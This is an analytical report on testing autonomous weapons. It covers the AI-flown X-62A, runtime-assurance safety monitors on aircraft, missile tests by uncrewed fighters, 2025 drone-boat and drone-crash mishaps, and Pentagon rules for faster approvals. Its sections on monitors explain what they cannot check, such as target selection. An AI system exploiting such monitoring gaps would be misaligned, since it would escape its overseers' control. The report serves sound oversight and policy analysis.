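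The team can check a simulator by recording its predictions before each live trial and comparing them with the results. If the simulator predicted 30 correct choices and the munition made 27, something important is missing from the simulation. If all 30 matched, the team has some reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but much less in different ones, such as a city or a blizzard.

### From evidence to a safety claim

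By the end of testing, a programme has results from bench tests of the fuze, trials on stored pictures, simulated attacks, unarmed flights and perhaps a dozen live shots. There is no formula for combining these results. The guidebook recommends an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to a specific claim about safety.

The main claim might be that a munition will not attack anything outside its assigned area during a test. It would rest on three narrower claims: that the munition knows its position to within 20 metres, that its software rejects targets beyond the boundary, and that the range can end the flight if either of these fails. The engineers would set out the test results and assumptions behind each claim. Anyone reviewing the case could then see that the first two claims both depend on satellite navigation, so jamming might invalidate both at once. That shared dependence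 would be easy to miss if the results were spread across separate test reports.

An assurance case can also become paperwork to support a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The method therefore works best when someone outside the programme has the time and authority to challenge the argument.

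In adversarial testing, testers act as an enemy would, trying decoys, jamming, false signals and odd combinations until the weapon fails. This is good for finding faults, but it can't produce a failure rate, because testers choose conditions that are difficult rather than typical. If they find no faults, how reassuring that is depends on their skill.

When the weapon behaves unexpectedly, the team needs to find out why. Cognitive instrumentation, as the guidebook calls it, records the steps of the software's decision, such as what it detected, how it classified each object and which action it chose. If a munition flies past a bus, the result looks correct on video, but the record might show that the software classified the bus as a tank and didn't attack only because it had run out of time. Engineers could also use the record to find out whether a wrong attack began with the camera, the classification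 or the choice of action, though it can't fully explain why a learned model classified something as a tank. On a loitering munition, the recorder also has to transmit its data before impact or survive the explosion.

Under task-based certification, officials approve a weapon only for particular tasks, much as a driver's licence covers a car but not a lorry. They might first approve a munition to find stationary tanks in open desert by day, then extend the approval to moving tanks or forest after more tests. This makes testing manageable and stops success in one setting from counting as evidence for another. But every new task needs its own trials, a weapon that performs tasks well separately may fail when it combines them, and a commander under attack may be tempted to use it outside its approved conditions. Engineers can build some of these limits into the weapon, for example through runtime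 assurance, if its sensors can detect when it has left the approved conditions.

The guidebook's methods are optional, unlike the manual's. The guidebook states that it is "not a directive", and it assigns no responsibilities. It also lists problems that no test method can fix, such as requirements for a system's behaviour that are inconsistent, subjective or untestable. If a programme requires only that a drone identify targets "reliably", its testers can't say how many trials would be enough.

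### Cuts at the operational test office

The manual and the guidebook both depend on people with the time and skill to use them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of a weapon's buyers would judge whether the weapon worked. The armed services run most of the trials, while the office approves test plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports them to Congress. Under the manual, the office also decides whether the programmes it oversees may depart from the rules for testing AI.

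On 28 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee important programmes properly, leaving troops with flawed weapons.

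The Pentagon had some grounds for wanting reform. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined policies for the purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. It found that they largely left out practices leading companies use to bring out complex products quickly. These include involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed digital models and collecting user feedback throughout. The GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

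But GAO was proposing that testers do more, and start sooner. A tester who joins a programme at the design stage and stays through every update works far more hours on it than one who arrives for a final trial. AI adds to the staffing needs because the manual requires test teams to include experts in AI or autonomy. Automation will save some of the time, and the services' own test organisations may take on part of the office's work, though those services also want the weapons. Outsiders can't easily tell how much scrutiny has been lost. The office's reports to Congress are one of the main ways the public learns that a weapon did badly in trials, and the office now has fewer people to write them.

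### GAO's review of ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it faster. The guidance rests on six tenets set out by the deputy defence secretary in 2021 and a 2022 plan that the Pentagon has only partly carried out. The tenets carry less authority than the test manual. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ.

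GAO surveyed ten military services, agencies and other Pentagon components between 12 June and 14 August 2025, asking each about one selected project, EconoTimes reports. The projects included automatic target recognition. Besides the gaps in requirements and monitoring mentioned earlier, four of the ten said their offices had not identified operational risks, while six said they had. This answer is the most relevant for testers because, under the manual, a risk assessment helps determine how much testing a system gets, so a team that has not identified the risks can't sensibly decide how many trials to run.

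Other answers were better. All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to, seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight, and seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment.

GAO's survey found gaps in some projects, but ten answers can't establish how common those gaps are across the department, as GAO itself cautioned. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. The components were also describing their own work, so some answers may have been more favorable than an inspector's findings would have been. A "don't know" about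 monitoring could mean that no plan exists, that the project is too young to have one, or that the person answering had not seen the plan.

The components replied to GAO before the guidebook on autonomous systems came out in September 2025 and before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, although GAO updated its project summaries until March. Practice may have improved since then because of the guidebook, or worsened because of the pressure for speed.

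Evidence independent of the survey shows that the central office, the Responsible AI Division, was short of staff and that its department-wide working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that during that gap, officials from four components ran into problems that more collaboration could have helped with. The division's staff had been busy with guidance on generative AI, among other things. The council has resumed its meetings, but GAO believes it could lapse again because it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet.

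The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. Hegseth argued in a January speech that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". That may be true of some office software, but nobody can compare those risks for a weapon that selects its own targets without estimating how often it selects the wrong one. The Pentagon needs testers to produce that estimate.

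## From the AI-flown X-62A to missile shots by uncrewed fighters

The best-known American tests of AI in a combat aircraft focused on safe flying and produced little evidence on how often software would choose the wrong target. They used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022, the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, let machine-learning software fly it for the first time. Until then the software had flown only simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Nine months later the software was dogfighting with a human pilot in another F-16, though neither aircraft fired a weapon.

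### Twenty-one flights and a dogfight

The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official Air Force account, describes how the testers increased the difficulty in steps. The AI first flew defensive manoeuvres against the crewed F-16, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have closed that distance in 1.1 seconds.

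Testers call this approach build-up. They begin with the version of a test that leaves the most room for error and move on only when the results match their predictions. The last step still carries risk, but a fault that appears in an early step does much less damage.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI with an independent switch. Defense News (2024) reported that they monitored the aircraft, switched between AI programs and never had to take over the flying. Kohler says only that they did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The X-62A also has a system that can disconnect the AI automatically. The number of times it did so would be better evidence of how well the AI flew, but Kohler does not give it.

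Officials also declined to tell Defense News how often the AI had won. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, explained that it aimed to show that the team could test such software safely. The win rate would still help outsiders judge the safety result, because an AI that kept its distance in the fight could have avoided a collision more easily.

Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an AI program, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. Such quick updates speed up development, but the 21 flights tested different versions of the software, so they can't support a claim about the final version's failure rate.

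The X-62A team also checked whether the AI obeyed combat training rules, respected the zones in which a weapon could reach its target and kept a clear line of fire, according to a Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). These checks were the part of the programme closest to weapons safety, but the quoted passage does not include their results.

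### How runtime assurance works

The automatic system on the X-62A is a form of runtime assurance. It dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that for a moment after a trip things still look as if they are going wrong, and then they slowly improve.

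The trips made it possible to fly what Gray called "completely unproven robots". He said the team rated every AI flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Kohler writes that machine learning had previously been off limits in such systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the basic parts of most runtime assurance systems. A monitor watches for an approaching safety violation, a backup controller always has a safe response ready, and a switch passes control between the primary and backup controllers. In the collision-avoidance system on ordinary F-16s, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Engineers have to prove that these simple parts work, but they don't have to prove anything about the complex software being supervised,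 which is a big advantage when that software is learned.

The difficult question is when to take over, because a fast aircraft needs a lot of room to turn. In a level turn, the radius is

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. At 200 metres a second (about 450 miles an hour) and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft heading straight for a geofence has to start turning at least that far away, and at twice the speed it needs four times the distance. If the monitor intervenes much earlier than necessary, though, the testers never find out how the AI behaves near its limits.

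Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that makes this calculation continuously in flight. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. Instead of switching abruptly, it then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

Command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = *e*<sup>−*βh*</sup>

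Here *h* is the predicted margin and *β* is a setting that determines how sharply the backup takes over. Suppose the engineers measure the margin in seconds and set *β* to 0.5. The backup then has less than 1% of the control at a margin of 10 seconds, 37% at 2 seconds, and all of it at zero.

The researchers tried this on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot, not an AI, flew the jet and deliberately tried to break the limits. The system kept the jet behind a geofence and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It also had to keep the acceleration between 0.2 and 4 g, but the jet went outside that range by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complex way than the system's model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as the pilot repeatedly tried to cross them and the system corrected its path.

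The researchers counted all 14 scenarios as successes, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 19%. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, but an AI might make mistakes that would not occur to a pilot. In an earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), researchers did supervise a neural network with a related method, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Singletary also runs a company that sells safety software for robots, so an independent trial would be useful. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026).

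### What a safety monitor misses

Runtime assurance enforces only the limits that engineers thought to include. In some of the 2024 flights, the X-62A lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest preventing this by adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack. Their system also could not yet avoid other aircraft.

A limit that prevents an attack on the wrong target is much harder to write than a limit on altitude. A monitor can check altitude with an altimeter, but to check a target it has to identify the enemy aircraft, which is the same problem the AI is trying to solve. An AI that mistakes a chase plane for the target drone can attack the plane without breaking a limit on height, speed or position. Runtime assurance for autonomous cars has a similar gap. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing monitors mainly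 check for collisions and leaving the road, not whether the car's high-level decisions still allow it to complete its journey.

A test range can partly fill this gap because its staff know where every aircraft should be. They could give the monitor each aircraft's position from the range's radar and have it block a launch if the selected object isn't the target drone or if anyone is near the line of fire. This would protect people during the test but would not work as well in combat, where nobody has a complete list of the aircraft in the sky. Testers would therefore need to record every launch the monitor blocked, or the AI would appear to have performed better than it did.

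The monitor also cannot control a missile after launch. A radar-guided missile with its own seeker can lock on to a different target in flight, as Hawley believes the Patriot interceptor did when it killed Lieutenant White in 2003.

The X-62A lacked the real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents needed to test target selection realistically, a US test pilot wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The sensor gap has since narrowed. In April 2026, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. This shows that the software can follow a real aircraft with a real sensor. Showing that it can pick the right target would require a test with several aircraft in view, only one of them a valid target. Pilots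 still fly aboard the X-62A so they can disconnect the AI, including in trials of software for evading missiles, The Aviationist (2026) reported.

### Four uncrewed jets fire missiles

Remotely piloted drones have fired at aircraft since the early 2000s, when an American Predator shot at an Iraqi MiG-25 and lost the engagement. TWZ's *Turkey's Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) also describes a 2017 test in which a Reaper shot down a target drone. The newer uncrewed fighters are jets that can fly much of a mission by themselves, usually alongside crewed fighters. Two of them belong to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme.

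Much of the public information about the Turkish and Australian shots comes from the manufacturers, in Baykar's *A New Chapter in Aviation History!* (2025) and a Boeing press release (2025). The main sources for the American shots are the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) and Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026), which quotes a second Air Force release.

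| Aircraft | Place and date | Target | Who authorised the shot | What the aircraft reportedly did by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, Turkey | Off Sinop, Black Sea, late November 2025 | Jet-powered drone, hit | Baykar names nobody | Detected and tracked the target with its own radar |
| MQ-28A Ghost Bat, Australia | Woomera, 8 December 2025 | Jet-powered drone, destroyed | An operator in an E-7A radar aircraft, according to Boeing | Moved into position to fire |
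| YFQ-44A, United States | Mojave Desert, announced 15 July 2026 | Digital | A human operator, under Air Force policy | Ran the firing sequence within limits set by a pilot |
| YFQ-42A, United States | Mojave Desert, reported 30 November 2026 | Digital | A human operator, under the same policy | Carried out operators' commands in earlier flights with inert weapons |

**Turkey.** The hit is well supported, since footage from the target drone shows the missile arriving almost head-on. Baykar and Yaylali, in the report *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* from the defence publisher Janes, date the test to 29 November, whereas TWZ gives 28 November. Who controlled the Kizilelma is much less clear. The head of the Turkish air force credited the drone, its radar and its missile in an official statement. But TWZ pointed out that the crewed F-16s flying with the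 drone could have supplied the target data, and that either they or a ground station could have controlled the drone. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the shot was semi-autonomous or say much about the AI.

The Kizilelma's weapons tests progressed quickly. It first carried weapons in September, dropped inert bombs by October and flew with this type of missile for the first time about ten days before the shot. On 19 November, Baykar announced in *Historic Trial for Bayraktar Kizilelma* (2025) that the aircraft had locked on to a crewed F-16 and scored a simulated hit. Such a test is safe only if the drone can't release a working missile, so the ground crew has to be certain of what is on board. In the later live test, the Kizilelma carried two missiles, one apparently inert.

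Five F-16s took part in the live test, and the commander of the air force and Baykar's chairman watched from two-seat cockpits. One jet was a safety chase plane. A chase plane can help range staff see what the drone is doing, but every extra crewed aircraft is another one that a missile with its own radar seeker could lock onto. The danger depends on how far away the F-16s were and which direction the missile flew, but Baykar doesn't give either detail.

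**Australia.** According to Boeing, an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 after take-off to oversee safety and the engagement. The crewed Super Hornet flying with it identified and tracked the target, all three aircraft shared the data, and the MQ-28 fired after receiving authorisation from the E-7A. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". It looks semi-autonomous under the US definitions, because a crewed aircraft had identified the target and a person approved the attack.

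The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms the range, the target and the role of the E-7A but does not name the person who authorised the shot. Its announcement *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) also mentions the Super Hornet. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports four human commands. A low count is a selling point, but it does not measure human control, because one command to attack a particular aircraft matters more than 50 small steering corrections.

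Removing the pilot also changed the ground crew's work. Sergeant James Howitt, an armament technician, told the department that he was used to doing checks with a pilot in the cockpit, and that his team needed new procedures to lift the missile onto the low-slung aircraft. The department said it took nine months to get from the idea to the shot.

**The United States.** A digital target exists only as data, so the two CCA tests could not show whether the missile would hit a real target. The YFQ-44A's missile was also inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The official term "live-fire test" therefore slightly overstates what was tested, although the aircraft did release a real missile and the range still had to keep people away from where it came down. The advantage of a digital target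 is that it can't fly into anyone, which a target drone did at Point Mugu in 2013.

According to the U.S. Air Force, CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White says the test showed that the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true if the operator chooses a particular target aircraft and approves the shot, and the software then handles the timing and release. But if the parameters specified only an area and a type of aircraft, the weapon would be autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

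New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that software from Anduril, the YFQ-44A's manufacturer, sought out the target and locked on, and that the only human intervention was an order from the ground to fire. This goes further than the Air Force's account. New Atlas also calls the missile live, which contradicts the spokesperson, so its description of the software is weak evidence.

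The second American aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, launched its missile from an internal weapons bay over the same desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Launching from a bay adds a mechanical risk, because the missile could strike the aircraft on its way out, but testers learn nothing more about target selection from it.

### From safe flying to safe firing

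Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that the success of the X-62A programme contributed to his decision to go ahead with the CCAs. The programme showed that a team could fly unproven software in a fighter, change it quickly and return the crew safely. But that success depended partly on the two safety pilots and a trip system that had been in use for decades. An uncrewed jet has no pilots aboard, so its testers have to show separately that its own safeguards work, including any equipment for ending the flight.

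The CCA tests also provided necessary evidence that the aircraft carries out an operator's commands. In the flights before the first shot, the Air Force checked this over the data link in a simulated environment. To establish human control, testers must confirm that the aircraft fires when ordered and find out what it does if the operator withholds permission, cancels it a second before launch, or loses the link after giving it. They can test all of these cases many times a day with a simulated missile before loading a real one.

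Each missile shot was a single demonstration. One success in one attempt rules out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 95%. The team behind each shot will have much more data from ground tests and simulation, but the public can't use the hits over the Black Sea and Woomera to estimate how reliable either aircraft is. The shots are even weaker evidence that the aircraft can select the correct target, because the testers launched the targets themselves and were expecting them.

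The time a person has to approve a shot also depends on the kind of combat. In December 2023 Kendall argued that "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose", because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react. His argument is strong for a dogfight at 2,000 feet, but all four missile tests used missiles designed to hit targets beyond visual range. Turkey's missile reportedly reaches about 40 miles, and two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour would take two minutes to cover that distance. A person can check a target in that time if the information is good. A record of careful approvals at long range will not show that human approval is fast enough for dogfights, if the Air Force later wants uncrewed fighters to fight them with real weapons.

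The Air Force awarded the first production contracts for both CCAs in June 2026, according to Stassis, a month before it announced the YFQ-44A's first missile shot and about five months before the YFQ-42A's.

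## US drone-test mishaps of 2025 and the drive for faster approvals

The uncrewed fighters fired their missiles without a reported accident, but other American drones had accidents in 2025. During Navy tests off California, one drone boat overturned a support boat and another ran over a stalled boat. Aircraft made by Anduril crashed in Germany, Oregon and Florida, and one of the crashes started a fire. The reports mention no live warheads or serious injuries. That year, the Pentagon began removing rules it blamed for slowing drone testing.

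### Three failures at sea

During a May 2025 exercise, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating many drones. The boats rejected their instructions and automatically went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's summary of the same investigation, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, puts the number of idle boats at more than a dozen. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and towing them all ashore took until 9 a.m. the next day.

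A dozen boats idling in the middle of an exercise become unlit obstacles after dark unless someone has planned for them, even if idling is a sensible response to a command they cannot interpret, at least on empty water. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software's configuration at once. Both statements could be true, since a dangerous configuration can run for one night without hurting anyone. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril said that the cause was a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed.

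The accident that came closest to killing someone happened in a marina on 23 June, when a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor. The drone's engine came on, and the drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The Navy ended the test early, held a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures, without describing them. Physically disconnecting the engine before a tow would be an obvious one, since no command could then start it.

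The third failure came in July. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another smashed into its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) reported that two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats. The main protection was that nobody was aboard either boat. Whatever collision avoidance the second boat had did not prevent the crash, and nobody stopped it in time. A standing rule to halt all nearby boats when one stalls might have helped, provided the halt command did not depend on the faulty software.

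A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two of Reuters' sources. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy's drone-boat procurement unit also came under review. Without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether the pause or the review addressed the fault.

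### Crashes and a fire

The table covers four mishaps with Anduril's aircraft. The details come from The Daily Upside, Chomsky, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, an article that defends the company.

| Mishap in 2025 | Fault | Injuries | Safeguard | What followed |
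|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X helicopter drone, Germany, January | A rotor problem, according to Anduril | None reported | It spun down near soldiers, so distance gave little protection | Anduril says it fixed the fault and soldiers flew the drone again in the exercise |
| Uncrewed fighter jet, California, August | A nail damaged the engine | None reported | The damage came to light after a ground run, before a planned flight | An aircraft of this type released a missile in 2026 |
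| Interceptor drone, Oregon, August | Cause of the crash not reported | None reported | The crash started a fire that burned 22 acres | Anduril's founder dismissed the criticism |
| Two Altius drones, Florida, November | Causes not reported | None reported | Both came down during tests at Eglin, a large Air Force base | The Air Force confirmed the demonstration but would not discuss it |

The Altius can carry munitions, but the first of the two drones was being tested for flight and surveillance. After an aircraft released it, the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. The second spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

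Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, said that the Oregon fire had covered 0.0002% of the test site, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). This can't be right if he meant the land, because 22 acres would be 0.0002% of 11 million acres, or about a sixth of Oregon. He may have been counting all the test airspace. He also pointed out that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons. That is a fairer point, because fires are common where troops shoot over dry grass, but it doesn't show whether the Oregon team had firebreaks and a fire crew ready.

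A range that calculates casualties only from impact and fragments, as is usual, will also underestimate how far harm can spread in a fire. Twenty-two acres is about 89,000 square metres, nearly 1,800 times the 50 square metres assumed for a drone crash in the earlier example. The lethal area was smaller than the burned area, because people can usually walk away from a grass fire.

### Failing on purpose

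Anduril responded to the coverage by saying "we do fail … a lot". It said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that journalists had picked out a few failures. A spokesperson told Reuters that test failures were a "natural – and intentional" part of improving the company's systems. The Daily Wire adds historical examples, including the American Corona spy satellites, which failed 12 times before one returned film. According to *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), chief executive Brian Schimpf blamed rivals who were "fighting dirty".

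The argument is basically sound. A programme that never fails a test is probably running easy ones, and a fault found over an empty range does much less harm than one found in combat. Anduril gives a good example from an Altius trial. Routine checks at a separate site revealed a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The team paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later.

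But the argument covers only failures that the team was ready for. If a prototype crashes inside a cleared area, the safeguards have worked, but if it lands near soldiers taking part in an exercise, only luck has kept them from being hurt. Besides the failed test, the sailors in May alleged repeated safety violations and misleading advice from the company.

Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and sent drones of this type to Ukraine before the two crashes in November 2025, so the crashes cannot be treated simply as a prototype's early troubles. The company's thousands of tests cover all its products and do not give a failure rate for the Altius. Anduril cited more than 2,000 flight hours for the drone but gave no details of the results, and Reuters could not establish how many flights had failed.

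In its reply, Anduril approvingly cited the view that an "85 percent solution" available today beats a perfect one that arrives too late. For a weapon, that depends on how the other 15% fail. An army can make up for munitions that miss or fail to launch by sending more, but sending more makes things worse if they attack the wrong vehicle.

### The drone memorandum of July 2025

On 10 July 2025 Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), which states that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". It mainly concerns small aerial drones of up to 55 pounds, so it did not govern the Navy's boats, and the reporting does not link it to the later crashes.

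The memorandum treats small drones more like ammunition than aircraft. It exempts them, "with few exceptions", from the services' airworthiness requirements and lets colonels and Navy captains buy, test and train with them, though these officers can't delegate that authority. They may also test non-lethal autonomous small drones in controlled conditions if they coordinate with the base commander. A colonel could therefore test software that follows a truck, but could not use this permission to let an armed drone choose one as a target. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, so senior review still applies to weapons above the directive's threshold.

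Hegseth ordered base commanders to work with the civil aviation authority to remove "inappropriate" restrictions and set up areas for live fire, combined-arms training and swarm tests. The services had 90 days to designate at least three national ranges with varied terrain, one of them partly over water, and were to share airspace and ranges with "appropriate separation for safety". More ranges could make testing safer, because a team with more room has less reason to fly near people. But the memorandum sets no separation distances, and services that share a range for swarm tests will need one person who can stop all testing there.

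Weapons boards, the panels that assess whether it is safe to arm a system, must answer requests to arm small drones within 30 days, though they can still refuse. The provisions on software are more difficult. The memorandum calls for updates within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and quick authorisation from a commander, and for daily data collection so that developers can retrain models every night. A cybersecurity check can show that nobody has tampered with an update, but not that the new model still distinguishes a tank from a bus. Programme managers could automate a check for that too, but the memorandum does not require one. It requires programme managers to be rated on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness, but does not include safety among the criteria.

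### Delay as a risk

The second memorandum, signed on 28 September 2026, covers equipment for stopping hostile drones. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on using this equipment in the United States, some of which contradicted each other, and a base commander would struggle to reconcile them with a drone overhead.

Under the new policy, every approval step has an owner, a deadline and a route for appeals. Commanders must weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using the equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office, ExecutiveGov reports.

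Delay also carries a risk, which safety officials can easily overlook. Suppose a base has a 1% chance each month of a damaging drone attack, and a new interceptor would stop half of them. Three more months of testing would then add a 1.5% risk of an attack that the interceptor would have stopped. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the interceptor has a serious fault, which the tests would find and which would otherwise have a 30% chance of causing an equally bad accident. Skipping the tests would add a 3% risk, so waiting is safer. If the chance of a fault were only 2%, skipping them would add a 0.6% risk, and deploying the interceptor immediately would be safer. The decision therefore depends on the chance of a fault, which only testers can estimate.

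ExecutiveGov, however, describes a signed explanation for refusals but no equivalent for approvals, so an unsure official may find it easier to approve. Asking for the same short record of both risks for either decision would add little delay.

Other provisions save time in better ways. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials must give an interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. Such approvals are useful if the conditions are strict, such as allowing a base to use an interceptor only over empty ground for 60 days, but risky if they rest on a handful of successful firings. The ten-day limit on legal reviews begins only when the lawyers have the information they need, so a developer can't trigger it with an incomplete file. But the lawyers will have little time to question test evidence about learned software. Passive sensors and other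 non-weapon equipment will not need an extensive review.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. It tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The main correction removes the post of deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, who would have helped to coordinate a "fielding review", and the sentence about that review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through JIATF-401's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. It may be only administrative, but it leaves one task force promoting faster fielding, coordinating safety reviews, collecting refusals and passing on the legal reviews. Test ranges separate the test director from the safety officer to avoid that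 kind of conflict.

Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months*, a Pentagon account, presents JIATF-401 as evidence that "speed and accountability can coexist". Its examples include more than $30 million of rapid purchases and clearer guidance for base commanders. These are signs of speed and better organisation but do not measure the equipment's safety.

### When is a change "material"?

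The memorandum's reuse rule forbids a service from repeating a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a "material change" creates new risk. Officials must also use clearances and test results from other services or agencies. This should eliminate a lot of waste. For example, if the Army has shown that a battery does not catch fire when dropped, the Air Force does not need to repeat the test.

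Suppose the Army has approved an interceptor that rams small drones, and its maker then installs new recognition software. The earlier findings about the aircraft, battery and launcher still hold because those parts are unchanged, but the software determines what the interceptor chases. On 10,000 stored recordings, the old and new versions might each make 100 mistakes, making both 99% accurate. If the old version's mistakes were all birds taken for drones, and 20 of the new version's were light aircraft, the new version would be far more dangerous.

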